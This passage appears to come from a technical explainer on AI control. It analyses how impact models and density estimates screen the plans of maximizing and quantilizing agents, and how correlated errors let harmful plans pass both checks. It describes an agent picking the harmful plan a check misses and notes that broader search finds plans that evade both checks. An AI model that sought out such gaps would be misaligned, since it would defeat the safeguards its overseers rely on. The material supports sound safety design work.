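| None | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Predicts both failures | 0.00014% | 0.43% |
| Misses the failure from C | 0.14% | 0.43% |
| Misses the failure from D | 0.0001% | 99.9% |

The two estimates protect against different dangers. If the impact model misses the danger of C, the low probability that a human would do C still keeps it rare. But nothing else prevents D if the model misses its danger, because D is what people normally do.

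### When both checks miss the same plan

Suppose an agent samples 1,000 plans from its base policy. Ten are harmful, and those ten have the highest scores. An impact model removes nine of the harmful plans and none of the harmless ones. The table shows how often different agents would choose a harmful plan.

| Agent | Without the impact check | With the impact check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Takes the highest-scoring plan | Always | Always |
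| Picks at random from the top tenth | 10 in 100 | About 1 in 99 |
| Picks at random from all plans | 10 in 1,000 | 1 in 991 |

The check reduces the harm from the quantilizer about tenfold, but it doesn't reduce the harm from the maximizer, which takes the tenth harmful plan, the one the check misses. An imperfect impact model is therefore much more useful when the agent's optimization is limited.

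A second check might seem to make the remaining risk very small. If two checks each miss 10% of harmful plans and their errors are independent, both miss 1%. More generally, if κ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both miss is

0.01 + 0.09κ.

At κ = 0.5 this is 5.5%. At κ = 1, which could happen if one network supplies both estimates, it is 10%, and the second check adds nothing. Requiring plans to pass both checks also blocks more harmless plans. If each check blocks 10% of harmless plans and those errors are independent, together they block 19%.

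Density estimates and world models could easily share errors. If both come from a language model that mistakes the shared directory for temporary files, the density estimate will treat deleting it as routine and the world model will predict no harm. Separate networks trained on the same logs could both miss a program that runs once a month. Similarly, Kalai and colleagues point out that some prompts that defeat safety training work on many different language models.

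Small tests may not reveal the overlap between two checks' errors. Out of 100 known harmful plans, both checks would miss the same one plan on average if their errors were independent, and about three if their errors had a correlation of 0.2. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Designers can make the density model and the impact model less likely to share errors by using different kinds of evidence, such as past commands for the density model and a record of which programs open which files for the impact model. Even if the errors are independent, the more harmful plans an agent considers, the more likely it is to find one that passes both checks.
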